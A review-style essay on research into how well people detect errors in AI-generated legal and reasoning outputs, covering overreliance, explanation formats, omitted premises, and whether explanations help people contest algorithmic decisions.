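Reviewers need to understand the law to catch errors, so AI could make review worse in the long run if it weakens that understanding. Earlier trials mainly evaluated the finished work. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools and found that o1-preview, a reasoning model, led to deeper analysis, while Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, did not add invented material.

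In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, published in April 2026, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota tested what happens when the AI is taken away. About 100 second- and third-year law students worked through four tasks on an obscure topic, restrictions that stay attached to an object when somebody sells it. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the tasks:

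| Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a memo drawing one rule from five sources | 75 minutes | One group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

Students in the AI group used Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a May 2026 podcast from the American Arbitration Association, Schwarcz explains that they had to upload the sources, ask for a synthesis, read the sources themselves, check the output and ask follow-up questions. These instructions matter because a student who skipped the reading might have learned much less.

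The AI group's first memos were 50% to 70% better, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. Once these students lost the AI, their comprehension was no worse than the control group's and their second memos were better, according to the abstract reproduced in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026). The researchers had predicted that they would do worse.

Schwarcz is confident that AI helped students understand the rule, because the advantage on the second memo disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the first. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* quotes him as saying that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer". But students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI had better notes. The statistical adjustment can't separate the effect of better notes from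 that of better understanding. The closed-book questions tested understanding without notes, and the reported result there is only that AI did no harm. That is still reassuring, given the prediction, but six questions are a coarse test.

A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) raised a different objection and suggested that the control group had too little time to absorb the sources. A member of the research team replied that the packet was only 12 pages, that they had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the control group used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. An average so close to the limit does not settle the matter, because it could also mean that many students were still working when time ran out.

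The revision task comes closest to testing whether people notice when AI makes something worse. Students with weak memos improved them with Gemini's help, but those with strong memos often made them slightly worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted changes that blurred their meaning, which is easy to miss in your own writing because you already know what you meant to say. This is plausible and would be a kind of overreliance, but chance could also explain part of the decline. Some memos score highly through luck in the grading, so the best ones would tend to score lower a second time even if nobody had changed them. A comparison group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the decline Gemini caused.

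The trial graded memos and test answers. Gemini wrote its text live for each student, and no errors were deliberately added, so a good memo might mean that the student had caught Gemini's mistakes or that there were few to catch.

### Ratings that depend on the supposed author

Lawyers may treat a text differently because they think AI wrote it. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) reports an experiment in which 33 Czech lawyers and 42 law students rated two short acknowledgements of debt. People had written both documents, and both met the legal requirements. Each participant saw one labelled "AI-generated" and the other labelled "human-crafted", and the researchers swapped the labels between two groups.

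The average correctness score was 4.69 out of 5 with the human label and 4.21 with the AI label. When participants compared the two documents side by side, 35 rated the one labeled as human-written more correct, seven favored the one labeled as AI-written, and 33 rated them equally. The effect appeared smaller among lawyers than among students, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Since neither document contained errors, the experiment could detect only unfair suspicion. A lawyer who marks down everything with an AI label might catch more real errors, or might just reject more good work. In signal detection terms, the label seems to have shifted the criterion, but the experiment could not measure its effect on d′, the ability to tell flawed documents from sound ones. The researchers could measure that effect by adding a defect, such as the wrong debtor or a missing due date,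 to half of the documents and keeping the labels as they were.

Lay people reacted differently in *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), which reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK, using 18 problems about traffic, planning and property. ChatGPT-4o and a lawyer had each answered every problem. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, on a nine-point scale. When they didn't know the source, they rated ChatGPT's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74, and a second experiment repeated the result with a smaller gap (7.08 and 6.82). When they knew the source, the ratings were almost equal (7.42 and 7.30). In the third experiment, a new group distinguished ChatGPT's answers from the lawyers' better than chance.

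These results don't show whether people can recognise bad advice, because the participants never judged whether an answer was right and the researchers did not score the answers for accuracy. In one problem, the council had refused someone permission for a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying to avoid fines. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits normally needs no permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special protections apply to the area or the building. If the lawyer is right, a reader who trusted ChatGPT might give up a fence they were entitled to build. A high rating for ChatGPT's answer would then be overreliance, but the averages don't separate it from high ratings for correct answers, which would be good judgment.

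Stated confidence also differs from action, since a person who feels ready to follow free advice in a survey may still call a solicitor in a real fence dispute.

### Reference answers in law and in medicine

All of these experiments needed a standard for a good answer, and law offers fewer ways to check one than medicine does. If doctors disagree about a mole, a laboratory can examine the tissue. Later tests or the course of an illness can settle many other diagnoses. Physicians disagree about hard cases too, but at least some of medicine's reference answers come from outside the group whose judgment is in question.

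The closest legal equivalent to a later test is an appeal. A higher court can overturn a wrong ruling, but only if somebody challenges it, and few defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases respond at all. The original ruling is an even less reliable standard. If Worledge and colleagues had treated the court's rulings as correct, all 188 files would have counted as valid, and a student who noticed that a claim was brought too late would have been marked wrong.

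They instead had legal academics and court staff turn the statute into detailed instructions, and trained students spent about 14 minutes applying them to each file. This makes the reasons behind each label visible, so other lawyers can dispute them. It also ties the labels to one interpretation at one time. The instructions reflect the requirements the court was using in September 2025. Several of its judges are considering a stricter view of hearsay, which would change what evidence is acceptable, so a file could go from satisfied to unsatisfied with no change to its text. Medical definitions change too, but a new definition does not change what was in the tissue.

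For open-ended legal questions, researchers often ask experts which answer they prefer. Reuters' *AI "beats" law professors in Stanford tutoring study* describes an experiment from June 2026 in which professors from 14 US law schools wrote and answered 40 typical questions about contract law. They then compared their colleagues' answers with answers from two Google AI tools, without knowing which was which, and judged the AI answer more useful to students 75% of the time. Blind comparison removes the bias that Harasta and colleagues found. But experts can still prefer a wrong answer, especially if it is clear and well organised, so this method is better for studying teaching than for studying how well people catch errors.

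Legal researchers can get firmer answers by separating questions of fact from questions of law. Almost any careful reader will agree on whether the account statement records a payment after March 2019, but two lawyers may differ on whether that statement is good enough evidence. A study could score reviewers strictly on the factual questions, report results separately for legal questions on which all the annotators agreed, and ask a judge to rule on the rest before the experiment starts. The default-judgment experiment had only 89 defects across 204 reviews, so some of these groups would have contained few defects. A study of this kind would need many more files or a set of seeded errors.

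## Laboratory studies of finding the error

Court files contain few natural errors, and lawyers may disagree about which verdicts are wrong. Researchers who want to know whether explanations help people find errors therefore often use mathematics, science or general-knowledge questions. They know the right answers, so they can decide how many wrong ones each participant sees. They can also put an error in a specific step and check whether people find it. The participants can be students or online workers, who cost much less than radiologists.

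The problems have to be the right difficulty. People may ignore an explanation if they can solve the problem themselves, and they will learn nothing from an explanation they can't follow. Palod and colleagues gave questions from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges to people who had finished high school, hoping that they could follow an explanation but not solve the problem unaided. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead gave undergraduates word problems written for schoolchildren, to study how people check reasoning rather than whether they can do the mathematics.

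### Accepting and rejecting answers

Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 125 people to five versions of the task. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants could earn 25 cents for each correct judgment. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw one kind of explanation: the full reasoning trace, a short summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

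People accepted 57.3% of the answers when they saw nothing else and 66.0% when they also read a one-sided argument. Accuracy was highest, at 60.4%, both for people who saw the trace and for people who saw arguments for and against the answer. Trace readers rejected fewer right answers, while readers of two-sided arguments accepted fewer wrong ones. A court that worries more about wrong judgments than about delays should therefore prefer the two-sided arguments.

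Palod and colleagues claim that only the two-sided arguments improved discrimination, but this is hard to reconcile with the similar d′ for the trace. The results for the summary also contradict the claim. People who saw the summary accepted more right answers (66.0%) and fewer wrong ones (51.0%) than people who saw only the answer.

The significance tests don't support the claim either. Readers of two-sided arguments were significantly more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032), but not significantly more accurate than trace readers (p = 0.933) or either of the other groups. The researchers compared each group only with the two-sided one, so they never tested the trace against the bare answer. That test would probably have given a similar result, since the trace group was just as accurate as the two-sided group. Even the 0.032 result is weak evidence, because the plausible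 range for the simple difference in accuracy includes zero (−2.6 to 17.0 points) and the researchers made 15 such comparisons, apparently without adjusting for the number.

The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high with a one-sided argument as with a two-sided one (p = 0.017). So if software presents an argument for its answer, it should probably present one against it as well. It is still unclear whether two-sided arguments are better than no argument at preventing people from accepting wrong answers, because that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.156).

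The objections in a two-sided explanation may also be weak. In a sample problem about an integral, the model's answer was right, and the case against it mostly listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting to halve the result. A reader could learn to ignore objections like that and then miss one that identifies a real error. Eight problems are too few to show whether this happens.

The effect of an explanation also seemed to depend on what people already knew. Before each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. The table shows how often they then judged the model's answer correctly.

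| Participant's own view | Answer only | One-sided argument | Trace summary | Full trace | Two-sided arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knew the solution | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 63.6% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it with time | 47.4% | 61.0% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Could not solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% | 57.0% | 58.9% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the solution did best with the bare answer, while everyone else did better with some explanation. This pattern is worth testing on doctors, who are experts on some cases and not on others. But the individual figures are rough, because each group gave only about 200 judgments in total and the table splits those three ways.

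Satisfaction surveys can mislead, because people judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. In those cases they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so general suspicion helped there, and a confusing trace may itself have been a useful sign that the answer was wrong. Making such traces read more smoothly might remove that sign without correcting the answers.

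### A general claim that became narrower

The kind of problem may matter as much as the kind of explanation. Cohen, Feng and Bloch ran three studies using both visual pattern puzzles and logic problems from the US law school admission test. In the abstract of an early version, they described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without consistently making them more accurate.

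The results in that abstract were already more mixed than the name suggests. On the visual patterns, compared with the AI's answer alone, explanations raised confidence but not accuracy and made people much less likely to recover from the AI's errors. People did significantly better when they saw the model's probabilities instead. On the logic problems, explanations from a language model led to the best accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of both probabilities and expert-written explanations.

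The current version, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), concludes that no single kind of support was consistently best. It calls probabilities only "descriptively strongest" on the visual puzzles, which normally means that they had the highest score but not by a statistically reliable margin. Citing the paradox as a general law therefore relies on a claim that the current version has replaced.

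The contrast between the puzzles still makes sense, because a reader can compare a verbal argument with a written problem line by line but has to translate a verbal account of a pattern back into shapes before checking it. Legal files are more like the logic problems and skin photographs more like the patterns, which would fit Xu and colleagues' finding that written explanations of photographs misled lay people. However, two kinds of puzzle are weak evidence for the comparison.

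### Locating the faulty step

Zhou and colleagues asked 125 students to find errors in worked solutions to school mathematics problems, which accepting or rejecting an answer doesn't require. Of the 500 solutions, 450 contained a seeded error of one of nine types, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a wrong unit conversion. Each student read ten solutions, said whether each was right and, if not, identified the faulty step.

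The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. The first showed the reasoning as plain text, the second showed highlighted text one step at a time, the third showed lines resembling computer code, and the fourth drew the steps as a graph, with arrows from each number to the results that depended on it.

| Display | Correctly judged right or wrong | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
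| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

People were significantly more accurate on both measures with each of the three interactive displays than with plain text, but the differences in time between individual displays were not significant. The graph's lead over the other two interactive displays in judging right from wrong was not significant either. The benefit may therefore come from features all three share, such as consistent colours for each number and a short summary of the problem beside the solution. Plain text lacked all of these features, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

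Nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% in the first column, better than any group did. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio to cover all nine error types without exhausting the students, but it gave each student only one correct solution, which is too few to show whether a display makes people see errors that aren't there. The second column is more convincing, because a student can't find the faulty step just by being suspicious, but Zhou and colleagues do not say whether this column shows the share of all faulty solutions or only of those that students rejected.

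The statistics also almost certainly contain a copying mistake, because the paper gives the same test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for judging solutions, locating errors and time. The comparisons between individual displays have different values, so the main finding probably holds, but somebody should rerun the tests. The displays did not differ significantly within any of the nine error types, which is unsurprising because each student saw only one example of each type.

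The school mathematics solutions here have only four to seven steps. ReasonDiag, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks*, is designed for traces with dozens of steps or more than a hundred. It splits the trace into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then searches the web for evidence on factual claims and translates the logical steps into formulas that a program can check. It marks suspected errors in red and draws arcs to the later steps that rely on them.

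The mathematics student with the 97-step trace started from the final answer and followed the red path back to a subtraction where the model had noted the need to borrow from the thousands column but never reduced that digit. In another trace, about baseball, a participant noticed that the model first described a statistic as uncertain and later treated it as a fact.

These are good examples of error diagnosis, but they don't show that ReasonDiag caused it, because all 16 participants used the tool and no comparison group read plain text. The researchers also reported ratings rather than how many errors people found. Participants rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. On 13 traces annotated by people, the automatic detector found 80.1% of the errors, but only 30.6% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The researchers deliberately accepted many false alarms because a missed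 error sends the user back to searching the whole trace. Still, someone who trusted the red marks would reject a lot of sound reasoning, so a proper trial would have to measure reliance on the marks as well as on the model's answer.

### Errors that leave nothing to see

The clerk's explanation in the debt case leaves out the account statement, though it contains no false quotation or miscalculation. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested how often people notice such omissions. They used pictures of everyday situations rather than mathematics, along with a model's reasoning about whether somebody's behaviour was acceptable. People can disagree about such verdicts, but the researchers knew where the reasoning was faulty because they had put the faults there.

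In one study, researchers made faulty versions of sound reasoning by removing an important premise, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Two annotators confirmed that the intended error was present in 95.8% of cases. Each of 800 online workers then read one piece of reasoning and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | d′ against sound reasoning |
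| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Important premise removed | 39.4% | 0.75 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 1.51 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 1.44 |

People were about half as good at detecting omissions as other errors. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have thought the missing premise too obvious to mention, in which case they were not really fooled. But people who missed an error of any kind agreed with the verdict about as much as people who read sound reasoning (4.08 and 4.21 on a seven-point scale), while those who noticed one agreed less (3.30). The researchers also used another model to label errors in the reasoning of six current models, and found that omissions were the most common.

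Readers also reported errors less often when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt" (40.5% of cases) than when its tone was neutral (47.0%). Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers scrutinize reasoning less. But both percentages are too low to be averages over the faulty versions alone, so they seem to include the sound reasoning too. The confident tone may have made readers less willing to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling faulty reasoning from sound.

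Models, like people, often missed omissions. When asked a general question about errors, a model caught 31% of omissions. When the prompt described the types of error to look for, it caught 79%, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. A prompt aimed only at omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Describing the error types therefore helped the model tell texts with omissions from texts without them, while the narrower prompt mostly made it report more omissions whether or not they were there. The study did not try this with human readers, although a checklist would be easy to test.

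### Predicting the model's next answer

An explanation might also teach people how a model behaves, so that they know when to distrust it. Mayne and colleagues' prediction test gave encouraging results, but the observers were language models rather than people.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with 28 volunteers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the related one. Then they saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and guessed again.

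After people saw the explanation, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy was 14 more correct predictions out of 700, with 100 predictions for each of seven kinds of follow-up question. Because the explanation always came second, some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the same question twice. A control group that guessed twice without an explanation would have shown whether it did.

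Explanations raised accuracy most, by six points, when the follow-up question only added background facts to the original question. They raised it by four points when the follow-up changed an assumption, but people were still right only 40% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They barely changed accuracy on follow-up questions that language models had written freely.

Participants' notes show how an explanation can help or mislead. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives free school lunches to eligible pupils, and a participant used that to predict the answer to a question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant inferred from this that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one.

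Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for the weaker model and about 15 for the stronger one, compared with two for people. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the models could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it was a poor substitute for a human reader.

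This is a reason for caution about the placebo experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, in which the same two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and judged the forecasts. In one task, the models estimated how far off a forecast of electricity use was likely to be. They were right 41.7% of the time with the underlying data and 39.2% when they also had the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the rise in their confidence on that task came from adding the data. Adding the explanation raised it by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale, which was not significant.

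In another task, the researchers corrupted the forecasting program's inputs. Explanations seemed to make the models less likely to flag the resulting forecasts as unreliable, apparently by giving ordinary reasons for strange numbers. The task would be worth repeating with people, because a neat explanation of a mistyped laboratory value might make a doctor less likely to question it.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

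*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI was almost always wrong.

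In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. In an experiment that also measured confidence, confidence rose with AI from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Whether people requested the advice or it appeared on the screen automatically made little difference.

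When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they asked for advice less often and got more answers right (17% instead of 10%), but they still did worse than people without AI. In a later experiment, where participants were reminded of the stakes before every question, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it.

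Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants saw nothing on the screen to indicate that. Other models, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly, so it was not foolish to expect a chatbot to know about films. The experiments do show how easily people accept an available answer instead of admitting that they don't know. They did not compare advice with and without explanations, so they don't show whether an explanation makes this worse.

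Feedback can correct such expectations, though slowly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed science questions with an AI that sometimes argued for false answers. People who learned the true answers became harder to persuade, but after four errors in a row the AI still persuaded them 61% of the time. The researchers suggest that by then people may have been unsure of their own answers and so had little reason to reject the AI's.

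### What carries over to clinics and courts

Omissions are probably also difficult to notice in practice, and may be harder to notice than in the laboratory, where everything people needed to check the reasoning was on one screen. A clerk would have to find the missing account statement in a long file, and a doctor might have to order a test. Experience could partly compensate, because a professional knows which documents or symptoms a good explanation should mention. The Default Assistant's separate requirement for sworn evidence helps in a similar way, because its output must address evidence that free prose might omit.

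The 85.2% success rate in finding the faulty step should not apply to law or medicine. The students understood the mathematics completely, nearly every solution was wrong, and each step built on the one before. Legal reasoning often combines several independent grounds, and a medical diagnosis may rest on many weak signs. A graph of such an explanation could show which facts support which conclusions, but another program would have to draw it and could omit the same fact that the original explanation omitted.

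Error rates differ even more. Half the answers were wrong in Palod and colleagues' study, nine in ten in Zhou and colleagues' study and nearly all in the film experiments, while the Default Assistant was wrong on about 7% of requirements. Laboratory results may therefore overstate how well any explanation works for a clerk who has just approved 30 correct verdicts in a row. The clerk also rarely gets the feedback that made people somewhat harder to persuade.

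Professionals also bring knowledge that isn't in the explanation or even in the file, which is one of the main reasons for having a person in the process. A doctor may know, for example, that a patient regularly forgets to take a medicine. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) studied people who knew something that the AI did not, and compared showing them no reasoning, brief reasoning and extensive reasoning. Seeing the reasoning increased their trust in the AI but made them use their own knowledge less. Most mathematics problems can't be used to detect this effect, because the problem contains everything relevant.

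Citations may be more useful than reasoning in such work. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment on general questions in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The clerk can check a cited source, but this helps catch omissions only if the clerk also asks which other documents should exist.

Park and colleagues' method would transfer well because it doesn't require everyone to agree on the verdict. Researchers could prepare a sound explanation for each debt file, then make one version that invents a payment, one that contradicts itself about the date and one that leaves out the account statement. For the last version, they would also have to give reviewers a space to write which fact or document the explanation left out, because reviewers asked to mark the faulty sentence can't mark one that is missing.

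## Challenging and correcting a judgment

A reviewer who spots an error can reject the judgment. The debtor learns of the judgment only after the clerk has approved it, and then has to persuade somebody else that it is wrong. To do that, the debtor needs grounds that the court will accept, evidence for them, and somewhere to present them. An explanation can help with the grounds, and it may also help a reviewer correct a judgment instead of rejecting it.

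### Grounds for reversing a decision

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) treats contestability as the counterpart of recourse, which takes the decision as valid. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), recourse is meant to change a future decision and contestation is meant to undo a past one.

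A hypothetical bank can't know which applicants will repay, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 70%. Its model puts one applicant's chance at 62%, and the bank refuses the loan. But the applicant's file lists an unpaid court debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. With the correct record, the model would have estimated 81%.

The bank could have gone wrong in several ways, and Freiesleben and colleagues rank them by how strong a case they give the applicant.

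| Level | Meaning | In the loan case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The decision gets the person wrong | The applicant would have repaid |
| Epistemic contestability | The person's true details don't justify the decision, given the risk the bank accepts | On the correct record, the chance of repaying is above 70% |
| Somewhere contestability | Somebody with similar details would get an unjustified decision | The bank would wrongly refuse, or wrongly approve, a near-identical applicant |
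| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for somebody similar | The model says 40% for a person whose true chance is 50%, and the bank refuses either way |

Only the first two levels give grounds for overturning the decision to refuse this applicant. The first usually can't be established when the decision is made, because nobody can yet observe whether the loan will be repaid. An applicant with hopeless finances who later wins the lottery would have been a good customer, but no evidence available to the bank could have shown that.

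All four levels measure the bank against its own rule. Freiesleben and colleagues chose this because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank is more likely to concede when held to its own standard than to someone else's. They deliberately leave out complaints that the rule itself is unfair, which are often the important ones in law. Such a complaint might be that 70% is too strict or that the model disadvantages a protected group.

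They then identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal.

The simplest ground for challenging a judgment is an incorrect fact about the applicant, such as someone else's debt listed in their file. To challenge the judgment on this ground, the applicant has to know what the file contains and what the model's judgment would have been with the correct entry. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to be able to resubmit their case with corrected details. Their proof that this makes the decision contestable assumes that the model is sound, an assumption that a bank relying on the model would find hard to deny.

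The applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better job. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that using more evidence does not increase the average error rate, provided that the decision-maker weighs all of it perfectly. Real reviewers don't, and there is usually no model to calculate how much a job contract should count, so the applicant has to persuade someone that it matters.

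The last kind, predictive multiplicity, is disagreement between models that are about equally accurate. Suppose the bank could have trained ten such models by the same procedure, and seven would reject this applicant while three would approve. Whichever answer is right, at least three of the ten are wrong about this person, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This seems a better reason for reviewing the decision carefully than for reversing it automatically, since most of the models would reject the applicant.

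### What the usual explanations can prove

Researchers often justify explanations of statistical models by saying that the explanations let people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues examine three common explanation methods and conclude that none is enough for this, even when the reader's intuitions about lending are correct.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have altered the decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $100 higher. The applicant may reasonably object that $100 should not matter. If so, the bank should make the same decision at both incomes, but the right decision may be to refuse the loan in both cases.

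LIME, a method that estimates how each factor raises or lowers the model's output in similar cases, might show that asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. That looks backwards and suggests that some of the model's estimates are wrong. But the errors may affect only other applicants, or be too small to change any decision.

The third method, Anchors, finds a rule that nearly always determines the model's answer, such as refusing people with two missed payments. An applicant who thinks a high salary should outweigh missed payments can conclude at most that the model is wrong about some similar person.

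Most models make errors somewhere, so a bank could concede all three points and still stand by its refusal. Huang and Grote reach a similar view by asking what usually goes wrong in automated decisions. They find that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect mistakes in data or computation. The applicant with somebody else's debt on file might learn that a higher income would have helped, but never hear about the debt.

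### Do language models' explanations do better?

These methods probe a model with altered inputs, whereas a language model's explanation contains claims about the case that people can check. When the Default Assistant's explanation gives December 4, 2022 as the date of the last payment, the debtor knows which fact to dispute and can use the account statement as evidence against it. The date is an incorrect fact about this case, so the error belongs to the second level in the table. The same is true if the explanation misstates the rule, for instance by giving the company six years to sue instead of four.

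The argument against the older methods does not directly apply to language models. A model's explanation can reveal an error in the decision it explains, though a reviewer still has to prove the error from the file or the statute.

The explanation may also be unfaithful, in which case correcting the date might not change the model's verdict. If the recorded reason for a judgment is a payment that never happened, the court should still reconsider the judgment, whatever went on inside the model. Unfaithfulness is a bigger problem if the court reruns the tool with the right date and treats an unchanged "Satisfied" as confirmation.

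Omissions are a bigger problem. The debtor can dispute a date that the explanation mentions, but can point out an omitted document only if they already know it exists. Debtors may spot omissions more easily than clerks because they know their own payment history.

A court could also check roughly for predictive multiplicity by running the tool several times, or trying a second model, and could send files with split verdicts to an attorney. But the 30% calculation assumes equally good models drawn at random from one training procedure. Ten runs of one language model could all read the wrong page, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the verdict is right.

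### Where a challenge can fail

Good grounds are useless to a person who cannot prove them or has nobody to show them to. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five points at which a challenge can break down:

1. The person gets no reason for the decision.
2. The person gets a reason but no means of checking it.
3. The person has evidence, but there is no body that will hear an appeal.
4. A body hears appeals but has no clear standard for deciding them.
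5. The person wins, and nobody corrects the decision.

Explanations give the reason for a decision but don't show whether that reason is accurate. An applicant who is told that a bank refused them because of a "high debt-to-income ratio" still cannot tell whether the bank calculated the ratio correctly.

The list applies only once a person wants to object. Most defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases never respond, and the Default Assistant's explanation goes to the clerk rather than to them, so they never reach the first point on the list.

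Stewart also collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, on matters such as hiring, credit, housing, benefits and criminal sentencing. Of these, 120 had been resolved.

| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The six failures with full access were all claims against online platforms, which US law shields from liability for much of what their users post. Evidence could not help these claims because the law did not recognise them.

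The US agency that enforces employment discrimination law successfully challenged a company's hiring software. The agency could compare the company's decisions across many applicants and show that the software screened out people over 55, and the company settled for $365,000. A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis, however, could not check the risk score used at his sentencing, and the state's supreme court upheld the score's use.

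The difference between 93% with some access and 9% with none is an association, which Stewart says almost certainly reflects selection. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access to evidence more readily when a claim looks strong, and defendants often settle once damaging documents emerge. Strong cases would then get evidence and win, even if the evidence made no difference.

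The way Stewart classified the cases adds to this problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could state a specific, testable claim about the system, and as having none if their claims stayed general. The access ratings may therefore partly reflect the quality of the case. Stewart classified all the cases alone, but rated 50 of them again two weeks later and gave the same access rating in 47. Some totals also disagree, with 11 resolved cases without access in one table and 13 in another.

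"Success" included settlements of $50,000 or more, so it doesn't mean that the original decision was wrong or that anybody reversed it.

The most relevant test of explanations compares cases with similar access to evidence. Among plaintiffs who had evidence, success rates were similar whether the organisation had explained its decision in detail (94%), vaguely (92%) or not at all (94%). All four plaintiffs who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. Four cases can't establish much, but they fit the idea that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot check it.

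Stewart proposes letting people test the system themselves, with up to 50 queries each. In an invented example, a 58-year-old applicant scores 0.42 on a hiring test with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71, and the employer has to explain why. Huang and Grote propose something similar, in which the person the decision is about chooses the queries, up to a limit.

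This would be harder to interpret with a language model, because just rewording the question can change its answer. An applicant would have to repeat each version several times to show that the graduation year caused the difference, and 50 queries might not be enough.

### Advice that leaves people where they were

Explanations of refusals often suggest or imply what to do next. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) tested whether acting on such explanations would work. The study is about recourse, but it also reveals a problem for people who want to challenge a decision.

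In one case, a family applies for public housing in the United States. The family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a suitable home, either of which disqualifies it. Google's Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. The explanation is true, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

Arunkumar V turned seven sets of rules into programs that give an exact decision. Three covered US food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four controlled access to computer systems. Twenty language models then explained refusals by these programs. Another program checked whether any change to the facts cited in each explanation could lead to approval while the request stayed the same.

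How many facts an explanation has to mention depends on how the reasons overlap. If three separate facts each justify a refusal, it has to mention all three, but if all the reasons share one fact, mentioning that fact can be enough. In six of the seven rule systems, a single correct reason was almost never enough when several applied.

On refusals with several reasons, the results varied widely with the model:

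| Models | Explanations that made approval possible |
| --- | --- |
| Five leading commercial models | 92% to 99% |
| Four larger open models | 44% to 97% |
| Eleven smaller open models | 23% to 70% |

With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%.

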